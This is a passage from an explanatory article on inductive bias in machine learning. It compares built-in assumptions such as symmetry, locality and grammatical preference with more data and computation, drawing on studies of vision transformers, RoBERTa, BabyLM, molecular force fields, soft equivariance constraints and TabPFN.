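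Data and training had more effect on the symmetry than engineering did. Adding an anti-aliasing blur step lowered a ResNet's error, but larger networks, more data or better training methods could lower it further. One of those training methods relied on blending images, which has no obvious connection with shifting them. The study compared existing networks that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate each factor's contribution. Wilson's explanation for the transformers' result is that a symmetry lets a network describe its data more briefly, and transformers have a soft preference for rules that compress.

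Symmetry learned this way is weaker away from the training data. The networks were less symmetric on test images than on training images, and even less symmetric on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and transformers lost about the same amount of symmetry, so convolution did little to prevent the loss here. Gruver and colleagues still expect built-in constraints to matter where a symmetry must hold exactly or extend beyond the data, as with the rotation of molecules.

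### How much text it takes to prefer grammatical rules

In language, the relevant assumption is a preference for rules about grammar over rules about the surface of a sentence, such as which words it contains. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how much text a language model needs to acquire this preference. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion.

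Each model then learned to sort sentences into two groups from examples that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first group had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained "the", and sentences in the second group had neither. The researchers then tested the model on sentences where the two rules disagreed, and scored its answers from −1 (always following the surface rule) to 1 (always following the grammatical rule). The 20 tasks paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

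Most of the models could learn either rule when the examples fit only one, so they could already detect the relevant features. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words, however, failed on two of the four grammatical features. When the examples fit both rules, all the models trained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rule. Only the model trained on 30 billion words often followed the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

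Warstadt and colleagues also measured how strong the surface preference was by replacing a few of the 10,000 training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Clarifying examples needed before the grammatical rule starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
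| About 30 billion | 10 or fewer |

Pretraining therefore acts like a change of prior for the later task, reducing the right rule's handicap. The handicap also depends on the rival rule. The models had little tendency to sort by sentence length, but a strong one to sort by capital letters. The evidence does not show exactly where the change occurs, because no model was pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and the public model was also trained on news, stories and web pages that the others were not.

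### Training on as much text as a child hears

Children learn the grammar of their language from far less data than language models do. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five, which range from 6 million to 60 million. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, this input is too limited to determine the right rules, so children must be born with assumptions specific to language.

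English questions are the standard example. To turn "The boy who can swim will win" into a question, English speakers move "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A learner could instead move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which gives "Can the boy who swim will win?" Simple sentences have only one auxiliary verb, so they fit both rules. Sentences where the rules give different results make up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children by one estimate and 0.22 per cent of the text that Yang and colleagues collected. In experiments, children apply the right rule consistently from the age of about four and a half.

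Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 million to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech at the smaller sizes, and tested them on questions and three other constructions of this kind. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the grammatical one got the higher probability. Neural networks did better than chance overall after 10 million words, but improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that a small transformer was right on 65 per cent of the pairs after 10 million words, where guessing would give 50. On questions it hardly beat chance with any of the amounts of training text they review.

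Yang and colleagues also built three preferences into their models, two specific to language and one general. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four difficult constructions. A sensible assumption can therefore still fail to favour the rule a model needs to learn.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, measures progress at this scale. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of training text and, in recent years, at most ten passes through it. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the tracks do not limit computation. They therefore test what a learner can get from a fixed amount of text. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs covering English grammar, Bazin and colleagues report that the best scores are 0.81 with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million. Individual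 people score close to 0.9, and the majority vote of a group of people scores 0.96.

Design mattered as much as data in this range. A GPT-2 model, which predicts each next word, scored 0.75 after training on 100 million words. ELC-BERT, which fills in hidden words and lets each layer use the output of all earlier layers, scored 0.80 after 10 million. Small models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia. Most models in the first competition still preferred surface rules, as Warstadt's models had, though the winner of the 100-million-word track had a weak preference for grammatical rules.

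Yang and colleagues think these results challenge the claim that children need innate grammar to learn the right rules. Bazin and colleagues reply that scores well below people's do not show that the rules can be learned without it, but add that the low scores do not prove innate grammar necessary either. The two groups disagree mostly about how well a model must perform to challenge that claim. A score of 65 per cent shows that the text contains usable evidence for some of the rules, but near-chance results on questions leave the best-known example unexplained.

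### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers tend to build in what they know because it helps within the span of a project, but general methods overtake the specialised ones as computation gets cheaper. Sutton also advised against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. He considered the world's complexity endless and thought designers should build in only methods for discovering it.

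Smith and colleagues say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result supports Sutton's claim about computation but not the advice about symmetries, because the convolutional network had a simple assumption about space built in and still kept pace with transformers at the largest budgets tested. The language results support the advice more, since Yang's hand-chosen preferences did not reliably help with the hard constructions and more text strengthened RoBERTa's preference for grammar.

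A proper test of the lesson has to separate the effects of removing an assumption from those of adding computation, and the 2020 table mixes the two. Its Large transformer was trained on about 390 million images, counting repeats, with the smallest collection and about 4.2 billion with the largest, which took 11 times as much computation. Steiner and colleagues held computation fixed by training for either 300 passes over 1.3 million images or 30 passes over 13 million. The larger collection gave clearly better results on 19 other visual tasks, but its advantage on ImageNet itself was much less clear. Training ten times longer on the larger collection improved results further.

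Removing an assumption that suits the data hurts performance less as scale increases. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained hybrids, in which a small ResNet processes the image before a transformer does. At a small computing budget, a hybrid reached 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with less than half the computation that a pure transformer needed to reach 84.2. At a large budget, both reached 87.1 per cent with nearly equal computation, so the ResNet's convolutional layers no longer helped but did no harm.

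Removing a wrong assumption lowers the error floor, so the advantage should persist or grow as data accumulate. Early vision transformers seemed to show this pattern against ResNets, but their advantage disappeared when Smith and colleagues trained a better convolutional network with a similar amount of compute. Locality and shared filters therefore seem to be helpful assumptions for photographs, and these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a built-in assumption is false.

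Computation also cannot always replace data. Steiner and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on about 3,000 photographs of pets, and however long they trained, the transformers never came near the accuracy of a network pretrained on millions of other images. Adapting the pretrained network also took far less computation.

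## Built-in symmetry compared with more data

The experiments on images and text couldn't show how much a false assumption hurts performance at scale, because nobody can make locality exactly true or exactly false of photographs. Symmetry allows a cleaner test. A researcher can construct a task whose answers stay the same under certain rotations, then train one network with those rotations built in, one with none and one with the wrong ones. The researcher can also vary the number of rotations to check whether a stronger correct assumption lets the network learn from less data.

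### How much data a correct symmetry should save

A group G is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, and |G| is the number of transformations in it, including the one that changes nothing. For the quarter turns of an image, |G| is 4. If a learner is invariant to G, the label for one input also applies to every input that the transformations in G can produce from it. A correct symmetry should therefore cut the data needed by a factor of up to |G|.

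Counting the modes of kernel regression gives the same result. An even learner keeps the even powers of x (1, x², x⁴) and drops the odd ones (x, x³, x⁵), so it has half as many modes to learn. This matches |G| = 2, since the only transformations are flipping the sign of x and leaving it alone.

The predicted improvement is a constant factor. If error falls as n^(−β), a model that needs |G| times fewer examples has |G|^β times lower error at every sample size, so the two learning curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. With 24 rotations and β = 1/2, the error is about 4.9 times lower.

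Adly (2026) points out in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* that theorists derived the factor for kernels and for networks with random fixed features, not for ordinary trained networks. Researchers often cite the factor but have rarely measured how the saving grows with |G|.

### The petal task

Adly's inputs are points in a flat ring around the origin. A point at angle θ has the label "yes" if cos(nθ) is above zero, so the ring has n "yes" sectors alternating with n "no" sectors. Rotating the ring by 1/n of a full turn leaves every label unchanged, so |G| = n, and Adly can set n to any whole number. Random errors flip 5 per cent of the training labels.

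Five kinds of learner share one small network with 1,185 weights:

- The plain learner uses the network as it is.
- The symmetric learner runs the network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs.
- The wrong-angle learner does the same, but each rotation is only 0.7 times as large as it should be.
- The penalised learner is the plain one with a penalty on large weights.
- The augmented learner averages over rotated copies during training but sees only one copy when tested.

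Adly trained each learner five times at each of eight sample sizes, doubling from 50 to 6,400. The table shows the smallest size at which at least three of the five runs reached 80 per cent accuracy.

| Petals (n) | Correct symmetry | No symmetry | Wrong angle | Saving from correct symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4 |
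| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Never | 16 |

The measured saving at n = 12 is larger than the predicted maximum of 12-fold, but the sample sizes are too coarse to tell whether the true saving exceeds it. The symmetric learner needs between 200 and 400 examples and the plain learner between 3,200 and 6,400, so the ratio could be anything from 8 to 32. The learner with the weight penalty never needed fewer examples than the plain one, and at 8 and 12 petals it never reached the target, so a general restriction on the network does not explain the saving.

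Adly describes the study as exploratory and chose its main measure after seeing the first results. That measure is the rate at which the saving grows with n, where 1 means that doubling n doubles the saving. The estimate is 1.28, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.92 to 2.05, which treats the sample sizes in the table as exact. In a smaller replication with new random seeds, an interval that also allowed for chance differences between runs was −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero growth. A test with more closely spaced sample sizes was inconclusive, with an estimate of −0.82 and an interval of −4.82 to 1.71.

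The replication also trained the networks somewhat differently. At 12 petals, the symmetric learner needed 1,600 examples and the plain one 3,200, a twofold reduction instead of a sixteenfold one. The reduction also depended on the target accuracy, since the estimated rate fell from 0.96 for a target of 70 per cent to 0.14 for 85 per cent. Adly's results support the claim that the reduction tends to grow with the size of the group, but they do not support a particular number.

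### The wrong rotation angle

The wrong-angle learner does the same computation as the symmetric one and averages over the same number of copies, so any difference between them comes from the angle. The abstract says that the wrong symmetry is worse than no constraint, but the interval it cites for the difference in rates, 0.79 to 3.26, is for the wrong symmetry compared with the right one. For the wrong symmetry compared with none, the estimate is −0.77, and the interval from −1.93 to 1.48 includes zero.

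The rate is an awkward measure of harm because it tracks how a gap changes as n grows. A learner that always needed four times the data because of a wrong symmetry would have a rate of zero. In the table, the wrong-angle learner needs between 4 and 16 times as many examples as the plain one for 3 to 8 petals, and it fails at 12 petals, where the plain one succeeds. The wrong symmetry is therefore probably harmful, though the evidence is five runs per entry on one artificial task.

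It may seem surprising that the wrong-angle learner succeeds at all. With 12 petals, it averages over 12 rotations of 21 degrees instead of 30. These do not add up to a full circle, so the averaged output is not exactly invariant to any of them. An n-petal pattern survives the averaging with its strength multiplied by

|sin(0.7πn) / (n·sin(0.7π))|

which is about 0.13 for 3 petals and 0.10 for 12. With the correct angle, the factor is 1. The network can still represent the target, but only by producing a much stronger pattern before the averaging weakens it. The wrong angle therefore acts as a soft assumption, and more data overcame it in most rows of the table. An exactly enforced wrong symmetry would be worse. Turning the 12-petal pattern by 45 degrees swaps every "yes" with a "no", so a network invariant to eighth turns could do no better than guess.

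### Molecular forces with 34 million examples

Adly's task has two inputs and at most 6,400 examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) studied a practical problem at a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. Chemists train networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the types and positions of the atoms, because the quantum-mechanical calculations that give the true values are slow. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it.

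They trained four designs on up to 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. All four are message-passing networks, which repeatedly update each atom's description with information from its neighbours. One has no rotational symmetry, and the other three have it built in but describe the geometry around an atom in different ways. The table gives the exponents for how fast the loss fell as data and computation grew.

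| Network | Geometric information it uses | Data exponent | Data needed for a tenfold cut in loss | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Relative positions, without symmetry | 0.31 | 1,700 times | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 370 times | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 100 times | 0.26 |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | 0.75 | 22 times | 0.40 |

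On these figures, the gap between the plain network and eSEN grows by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold increase in computation. The models ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware instead of counting operations, so eSEN's more complicated arithmetic did not cancel its advantage. They conclude that designers should not leave a model to learn symmetry on its own, especially at large scale.

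They also trained the plain network towards symmetry by adding a loss on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This slightly raised the data exponent and lowered the exponent for model size, so the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each molecule now took six times the computation, so the plain network did worse for a given compute budget than it had without the extra loss.

Symmetry alone cannot explain the exponents, however. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their data exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75. More detailed directional features also improved eSEN's compute exponent without changing its symmetry. The data exponents of EGNN and the plain network, which lacks the symmetry, differ by only 0.08. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a network's ability to represent directions in detail, which a symmetric design makes easier to build in.

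Known theory does not predict such large differences either. Rotations account for only three of the coordinates that describe a molecule. For 20 atoms and s = 1, removing three of 60 coordinates would change the classical rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) from n^(−0.032) to n^(−0.034). Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point about the number of coordinates and call for a theory that explains their result.

### Parallel curves and plain transformers

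A study of colliding objects gave results closer to the |G| prediction. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide, and trained networks to predict the objects' next positions from the previous two. They compared a standard transformer with one that has rotations, reflections and shifts built in, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. The compute exponents were 0.27 for the standard network and 0.24 for the symmetric one, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The symmetric network's loss was about half the standard one's at every budget.

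At these exponents, loss falls so slowly that the plain network would need roughly 13 to 19 times as much computation to halve its loss. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and report that two of their networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The symmetric network used its processors less efficiently, so its advantage on real hardware could be small.

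Some prominent systems have dropped built-in symmetry altogether. The best-known is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers found the network did not need rotational symmetry and left it out "to simplify the machine learning architecture". This shows that a network without built-in symmetry can work well enough, but a symmetric one might have worked as well or better.

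Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, compared an ordinary transformer with an eSEN on molecules. The transformer had a billion weights, no built-in symmetry and no rule that nearby atoms matter more. They trained it on 4 million molecules, which they randomly rotated during training. The eSEN had 6 million weights and received a similar amount of training computation.

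| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer predicted energies 9 per cent more accurately and ran faster, but its force errors were 41 per cent larger. It had also learned to give the most attention weight to atoms within about 6 to 12 ångströms, the range at which designers of molecular networks usually cut off interactions.

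Other recent results are mixed. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained networks trained on large, varied datasets match the best symmetric ones. In *Zatom-1* (2026), however, a symmetric version of a plain transformer for molecules learned faster and scored higher than the plain one. The developers conclude that researchers have accepted too readily that symmetric networks are slower and harder to train.

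### Why the studies disagree

These studies used different plain networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because training became unstable as they made them larger. They used a plain message-passing network instead, which got worse with more layers. If their fitted curves hold at the budget Kreiman's group used, eSEN's loss should be about 25 times lower than the plain network's. Kreiman's transformer had force errors only 1.4 times eSEN's. The two studies use different data and measures, and the curves may not extend that far, but the large difference between these ratios suggests that the plain transformer scales much better than the plain message-passing network.

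The comparison may also have put eSEN at a disadvantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should grow together, so the eSEN with 6 million weights was probably too small for the budget, and a larger one might have done better.

Tuning adds further uncertainty. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that symmetric networks are often difficult to train and need careful tuning, and that designers have fewer standard recipes for them. *How to scale your HEP ML models*, a particle-physics study, found that the best batch size and learning rate both grew with the training budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned three of their designs at about a million weights and used a formula to adjust the learning rate for larger ones, but for eSEN they adopted settings from earlier work. Some of the difference between the designs' exponents could come from settings that suited one design better than another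 as it grew.

Augmentation, here meaning training on randomly rotated copies, helps only when the network sees each example many times. In Brehmer's experiments, it made no difference when every example was new. With little data and thousands of passes through it, the augmented plain transformer matched the symmetric one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested up to 100 passes on 1 per cent of their data and found that augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap to eSEN kept growing. The results may differ because of the number of passes or the task. With enough passes, augmentation can save as much data as a built-in symmetry, but it requires more computation.

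Adly's augmented learner never reached the target with three or more petals. This seems to contradict the point above, but we can learn little from it about ordinary augmentation, in which the learner has to give the right answer for each rotated copy separately. Adly's training loss depended only on the average output over the rotated copies, so the output for a single copy could be wrong. When Adly also averaged over copies at test time, the learner matched the symmetric one exactly, because the two computations are then identical.

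A built-in symmetry also adds computation for each example. Adly's symmetric learner processes n copies of each example, so if it needs n times fewer examples, the total computation is about the same. Such a symmetry saves data, which matters most when labels are expensive. A more efficient design can save both data and computation. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer with only the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron built in. Its force error was 9.33, against 12.64 for a small eSEN, and it processed molecules 2.6 times as fast.

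A plain network can also learn approximate symmetry quickly if it has enough data. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) trained a network without exact rotational symmetry on 950,000 molecular examples and measured how much of its loss came from treating rotated molecules inconsistently. That share fell to 0.1 per cent within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. With only 500 or 5,000 examples, the inconsistency kept growing during training. So with plenty of data, inconsistency probably explains little of a plain network's remaining disadvantage, which may come from what the network can represent or how easily it trains. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) suggests that augmentation alone may be too weak a guide for large networks. It trained a transformer to make its internal descriptions of molecules symmetric too, and the more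 symmetric these were, the more accurate its predictions.

Approximate symmetry may not be good enough for every use. Kreiman's group rotated molecules and compared the predicted forces with the original predictions rotated the same way. The cosine of the angle between them averaged more than 0.99, but a cosine of 0.99 still means an error of about 8 degrees. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies a much stricter test, on which networks with built-in rotational symmetry score above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while those that learned it score near zero. Among networks that have rotations built in but must learn mirror symmetry from data, some learned it to the limit of numerical precision and others failed, and training set size alone did not predict which. A built-in symmetry also holds for orientations missing from the training data, as Wang's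 wedge experiment showed.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Rotations are exact symmetries in these molecular tasks, so a strict constraint doesn't rule out the correct function. Many real-world symmetries are only approximate. Photographs, for instance, are usually upright, which is why the leaky network of Edixhoven and colleagues beat the exactly symmetric one on upright pictures.

A small calculation shows when relaxing a constraint should help. The target is again x² + 0.3x, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and label noise of variance 1. Three learners estimate the even part the same way, so the table leaves out the error from that part. The strict learner allows no odd part, the free learner fits a term bx without restriction, and the relaxed learner fits bx but adds a penalty of 11b² to its total squared error.

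| Examples | Strict | Free | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.0010 | 0.00097 |

The strict learner has a lower error than the free one with 10 examples, but 30 times the free learner's error with 1,000. The relaxed learner has the lowest error at every size. Its advantage over the better of the other two is greatest at around 30 examples, where its error is roughly half that of either. By 1,000 examples, that advantage has almost disappeared because the data determine b well.

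This penalty, the noise variance divided by 0.3², is the best possible, but in practice nobody would know the 0.3. With a penalty ten times heavier, the relaxed learner's error at 100 examples is 0.018, worse than the free learner's but still better than the strict one's. At 1,000 examples it is 0.0024, while the strict learner's is still 0.030.

Sometimes one can avoid the choice by building in only the part of a symmetry that holds. The equations of fluid flow have no preferred direction, but a simulation on a cubic grid does, and only the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself remain exact symmetries. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, built those 24 rotations into a network that predicts the effect of turbulence too fine for the grid to capture. The network had about half as many weights as a plain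 network trained on rotated copies of the data, and its predictions were closer to the true values in every test on new flow conditions.

Another way is to give the network the information that breaks the symmetry. Gravity points down, so falling objects do not behave the same in every orientation. Brehmer's group supplied the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene, which made the symmetry exact again.

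## Choosing between more data and a different assumption

When a learner keeps making the same kind of mistake, the right fix depends on the cause. It may be more examples, a different assumption, or something else, such as corrected labels.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that the remedy failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class excludes the target | A larger class, or a different assumption | More variance, and the work of redesign | The fitted error floor stays where it was |
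| The assumption disfavours the target | More data of the same kind, or a weaker preference | Labels, or more variance | Error falls more slowly than the curve forecast, or test error rises as training error falls |
| The data do not separate the target from its rivals | Examples on which plausible rules disagree | Finding or making unusual cases | The learner fits the new cases in training but still fails on others like them |
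| The training method misses the target | A different optimiser, starting point or design | Computing time | The learner still cannot recover a planted rule |
| The labels are noisy, or the inputs lack information | Better labels or extra measurements | Relabelling or new equipment | Every learner still stops at the old error |

If the learner's class excludes the target, the learner needs a larger or different class, because more examples only help it choose among the rules it already has. The change usually raises the variance, so the new learner may do worse with the data available now and still be the better choice, as with the crossing learning curves.

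If the assumption disfavours the target function without ruling it out, either more data or a weaker preference can work. Weakening the preference is easier to try first because it needs no new labels.

When the data are uninformative, the learner needs different examples. In the earlier case of a 100-bit handicap, one example from the region where the rules disagreed was as useful as about 1,000 ordinary ones, so it was worth paying up to about 1,000 times as much for it.

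A failed remedy helps with the diagnosis, provided one changes only one thing at a time.

### Softening an assumption

Replacing a hard assumption with a soft one keeps most of the benefit and removes the risk of an error floor. In Wilson's polynomial comparison, described earlier, a 15th-order polynomial with larger penalties on higher powers of x did at least as well at every sample size as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial.

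With n examples and noise of variance σ², noise adds an average squared error of 3σ²/n at the training inputs when least squares fits the three coefficients of a quadratic, and 16σ²/n when it fits the 16 coefficients of a 15th-order polynomial. The quadratic therefore has the advantage on small samples, but if the target is more complicated, more data cannot remove all of its error. The penalised polynomial mostly avoids both problems. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 4 to the penalty on x² and 32,768 on x¹⁵, so the fit includes large high-power terms only when they greatly reduce the error on the data.

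The form of the penalty matters. Christopher Bishop argued in his 2006 textbook that a Bayesian comparison of polynomials favours an intermediate order over a high one. Wilson traces this result to a prior that treats every coefficient alike, under which a high-order polynomial is unlikely to produce realistic data. A prior that shrinks the higher coefficients could have favoured an arbitrarily high order. This soft preference for low-order terms can still be wrong, and a learner with it would need many more examples to learn x¹⁵ alone than to learn a quadratic.

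The same idea works for neural networks. One could start with a fully connected network and penalise the weights that a convolutional network lacks, along with any differences between weights that it would share. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, describe a more practical method. Each layer adds the output of a symmetric set of weights A to that of an unrestricted set B, and training minimises the usual loss plus

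‖A‖²/(2σ_A²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_B²)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights and σ_A is larger than σ_B. The learner therefore explains what it can with A and uses B for the rest.

Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and we assume that swapping the two inputs doesn't change the output, which requires w₁ = w₂. The weights (3, 2) are the sum of a symmetric part, (2.5, 2.5), and a remainder, (0.5, −0.5). With the values that Finzi and colleagues used, σ_A² = 100,000 and σ_B² = 1, the penalty is about 0.00006 for the symmetric part and 0.25 for the remainder. The learner will therefore prefer (3, 2) to (2.5, 2.5) only if the unequal weights raise the log-probability of the data by more than about 0.25. If they raise it by 0.01 per example on average, about 25 examples are enough.

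The symmetric weights are still penalized less even if σ_B is larger than σ_A, because B can also represent them and the variances of A and B add. Finzi and colleagues found that the exact values of σ_A and σ_B made little difference as long as σ_A was large enough to fit the data.

They tested the method on two simulated physics problems, one about the inertia of a set of masses and one about a double pendulum. Each problem came in three versions, in which the symmetry held exactly, approximately (wind blew on the pendulum, for example) or not at all. Over ten runs of each, the softened network matched a strictly symmetric network when the symmetry was exact, matched an ordinary network when there was no symmetry, and beat both when the symmetry was approximate. The method also improved learning in simulated walking robots, whose contact with the ground breaks the symmetry. Its main drawback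 is that every layer needs a full set of unrestricted weights as well as the symmetric ones.

### When to keep an exact constraint

Wilson, a co-author of that study, concludes that hard restrictions are "not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable". A designer can rarely be sure that an assumption holds exactly, and a model with a soft version of the assumption can learn a nearly exact symmetry from little data.

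In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular experiments, networks with built-in rotational symmetry improved faster with scale than a plain network did, even when training pushed the plain network towards symmetry. This is evidence that exact constraints can improve scaling, but the experiments did not test Finzi's method, because the plain network lacked the symmetric path that Finzi's method includes.

The other reply is that a built-in symmetry also holds for inputs unlike the training data, as Lippmann and Hamprecht point out. They add that physically consistent predictions matter especially for keeping long simulations stable. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tests plain networks, which have no built-in symmetry, on three-dimensional rotations. After training on rotated copies, the plain network matched the symmetric network's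 score but never became exactly symmetric. When the training data covered only some orientations, larger plain networks did not close the gap in either score or symmetry.

The same work then tries a version of Finzi's method, which it calls "a tunable dial, not a free lunch". The penalty is the average squared output of the unrestricted path, multiplied by an adjustable number. That average covers only the training inputs, so the penalty does not directly limit the path's output on other inputs.

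An exact constraint is the better choice when a physical law guarantees the symmetry, the inputs include everything that could break it, and the system must work on unfamiliar cases. Otherwise, a soft constraint is safer.

### Learning the assumption

A program can also choose its own assumption. Gordon and desJardins describe this as a search on several levels. The learner searches for a rule at the lowest level, for a good hypothesis class or search order at the next, and sometimes for a good way to do that second search at a third. They add that such a system "is itself just another bias". Their main defense of the extra levels is that they save engineering work. For example, if an expert knows which 50 of 200 features matter, it is easier to mark those 50 than to mark every relevant rule.

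*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) uses the example of a program that learns when a certain method will solve an integral. The method works for cos⁵x and cos⁷x but fails for even powers. The program's language can describe an exponent only as a particular number, any integer or any real number. None of these descriptions covers both 5 and 7 without also covering even numbers, so if the labels are correct, the language cannot express the target concept.

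The program could repair its language by adding the term "5 or 7", or "any integer except that even one". Both fit the examples, but neither captures why the method works. The program can find a third term by analysing the method, which splits off one factor of cos x, rewrites the rest as a power of 1 − sin²x, and substitutes u = sin x. This leaves a polynomial only if (c − 1)/2 is a whole number, where c is the exponent of cos x, so the program adds the term "odd integer".

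Utgoff and Mitchell expected many proposed terms to be wrong and to clutter the language unless the program could withdraw them. They suggested choosing new examples to settle doubtful cases. Here, cos⁹x would rule out "5 or 7", and a different even power would rule out "any integer except that even one". The method still relies on an assumption, now in the analysis, because the program can invent only terms that its knowledge of integration leads to.

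Baxter gave a statistical account of the same idea. His learner faces many related tasks, such as recognising different people's faces, and has a family of hypothesis classes to choose from. It picks the class whose best rule for each task gives the lowest average error across the tasks, then uses that class for new ones. In his main application, a network with W weights turns each input into k features shared by all the tasks, and each task needs only its own simple combination of them.

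Baxter proved that the number of examples sufficient for each task grows roughly in proportion to k + W/n, where k is the number of features, W the number of weights and n the number of tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, the formula gives 10,010 for a single task, 110 for 100 tasks and 20 for 1,000. A new task from the same source then needs a number of examples proportional only to k. But to guarantee that the features will suit new tasks, the number of training tasks must grow in proportion to W. These are upper limits, so learners may need fewer examples and tasks. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for 2,600 others.

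The guarantee applies to the average error across tasks, so the error on some tasks can still be large. If the best rules in the chosen class have an average error of 0.02, up to one task in ten could have an error of 0.2 or more. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". If the family contains no suitable class, he sees "no hope" of a small error, however many tasks the learner sees. He argues that choosing a family is often easier than choosing a single class, because one only has to assume that useful shared features exist, without naming them.

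### Assumptions learned from synthetic tables

TabPFN, a series of networks from the company Prior Labs, learns its assumptions from artificial data. It predicts one column of a table from the others, as when a bank predicts which borrowers will default. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the training tables are made. For each table, a generator draws a random diagram of variables connected by arrows, fills in values for the variables with no incoming arrows, and computes each of the others from the variables that point to it, using random formulas and noise. Some variables become the table's input columns, and one becomes the column to predict.

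During pretraining, the network learns from a vast number of these tables to predict the answers for some rows from other rows whose answers are given. A user then gives it a real table, and it makes predictions without any change to its weights. These predictions approximate Bayesian inference with the generator as the prior. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that this approach takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

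The assumption and some of its faults are now in the generator. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on data with rapid oscillations until its developers improved the oscillating formulas in the generator. Other developers use different generators. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a model called Mitra mixes causal diagrams with collections of decision trees.

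This approach now leads on ordinary tabular data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The model's strongest version won 96 per cent of comparisons against the best method without such pretraining.

The advantage of pretrained models shrinks when the test cases differ systematically from the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work at Prior Labs, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Pretrained models performed best on small tables with randomly chosen test rows. Trees and conventional networks performed best on large tables and on grouped ones, where a model might have to make predictions for a hospital not in the training data.

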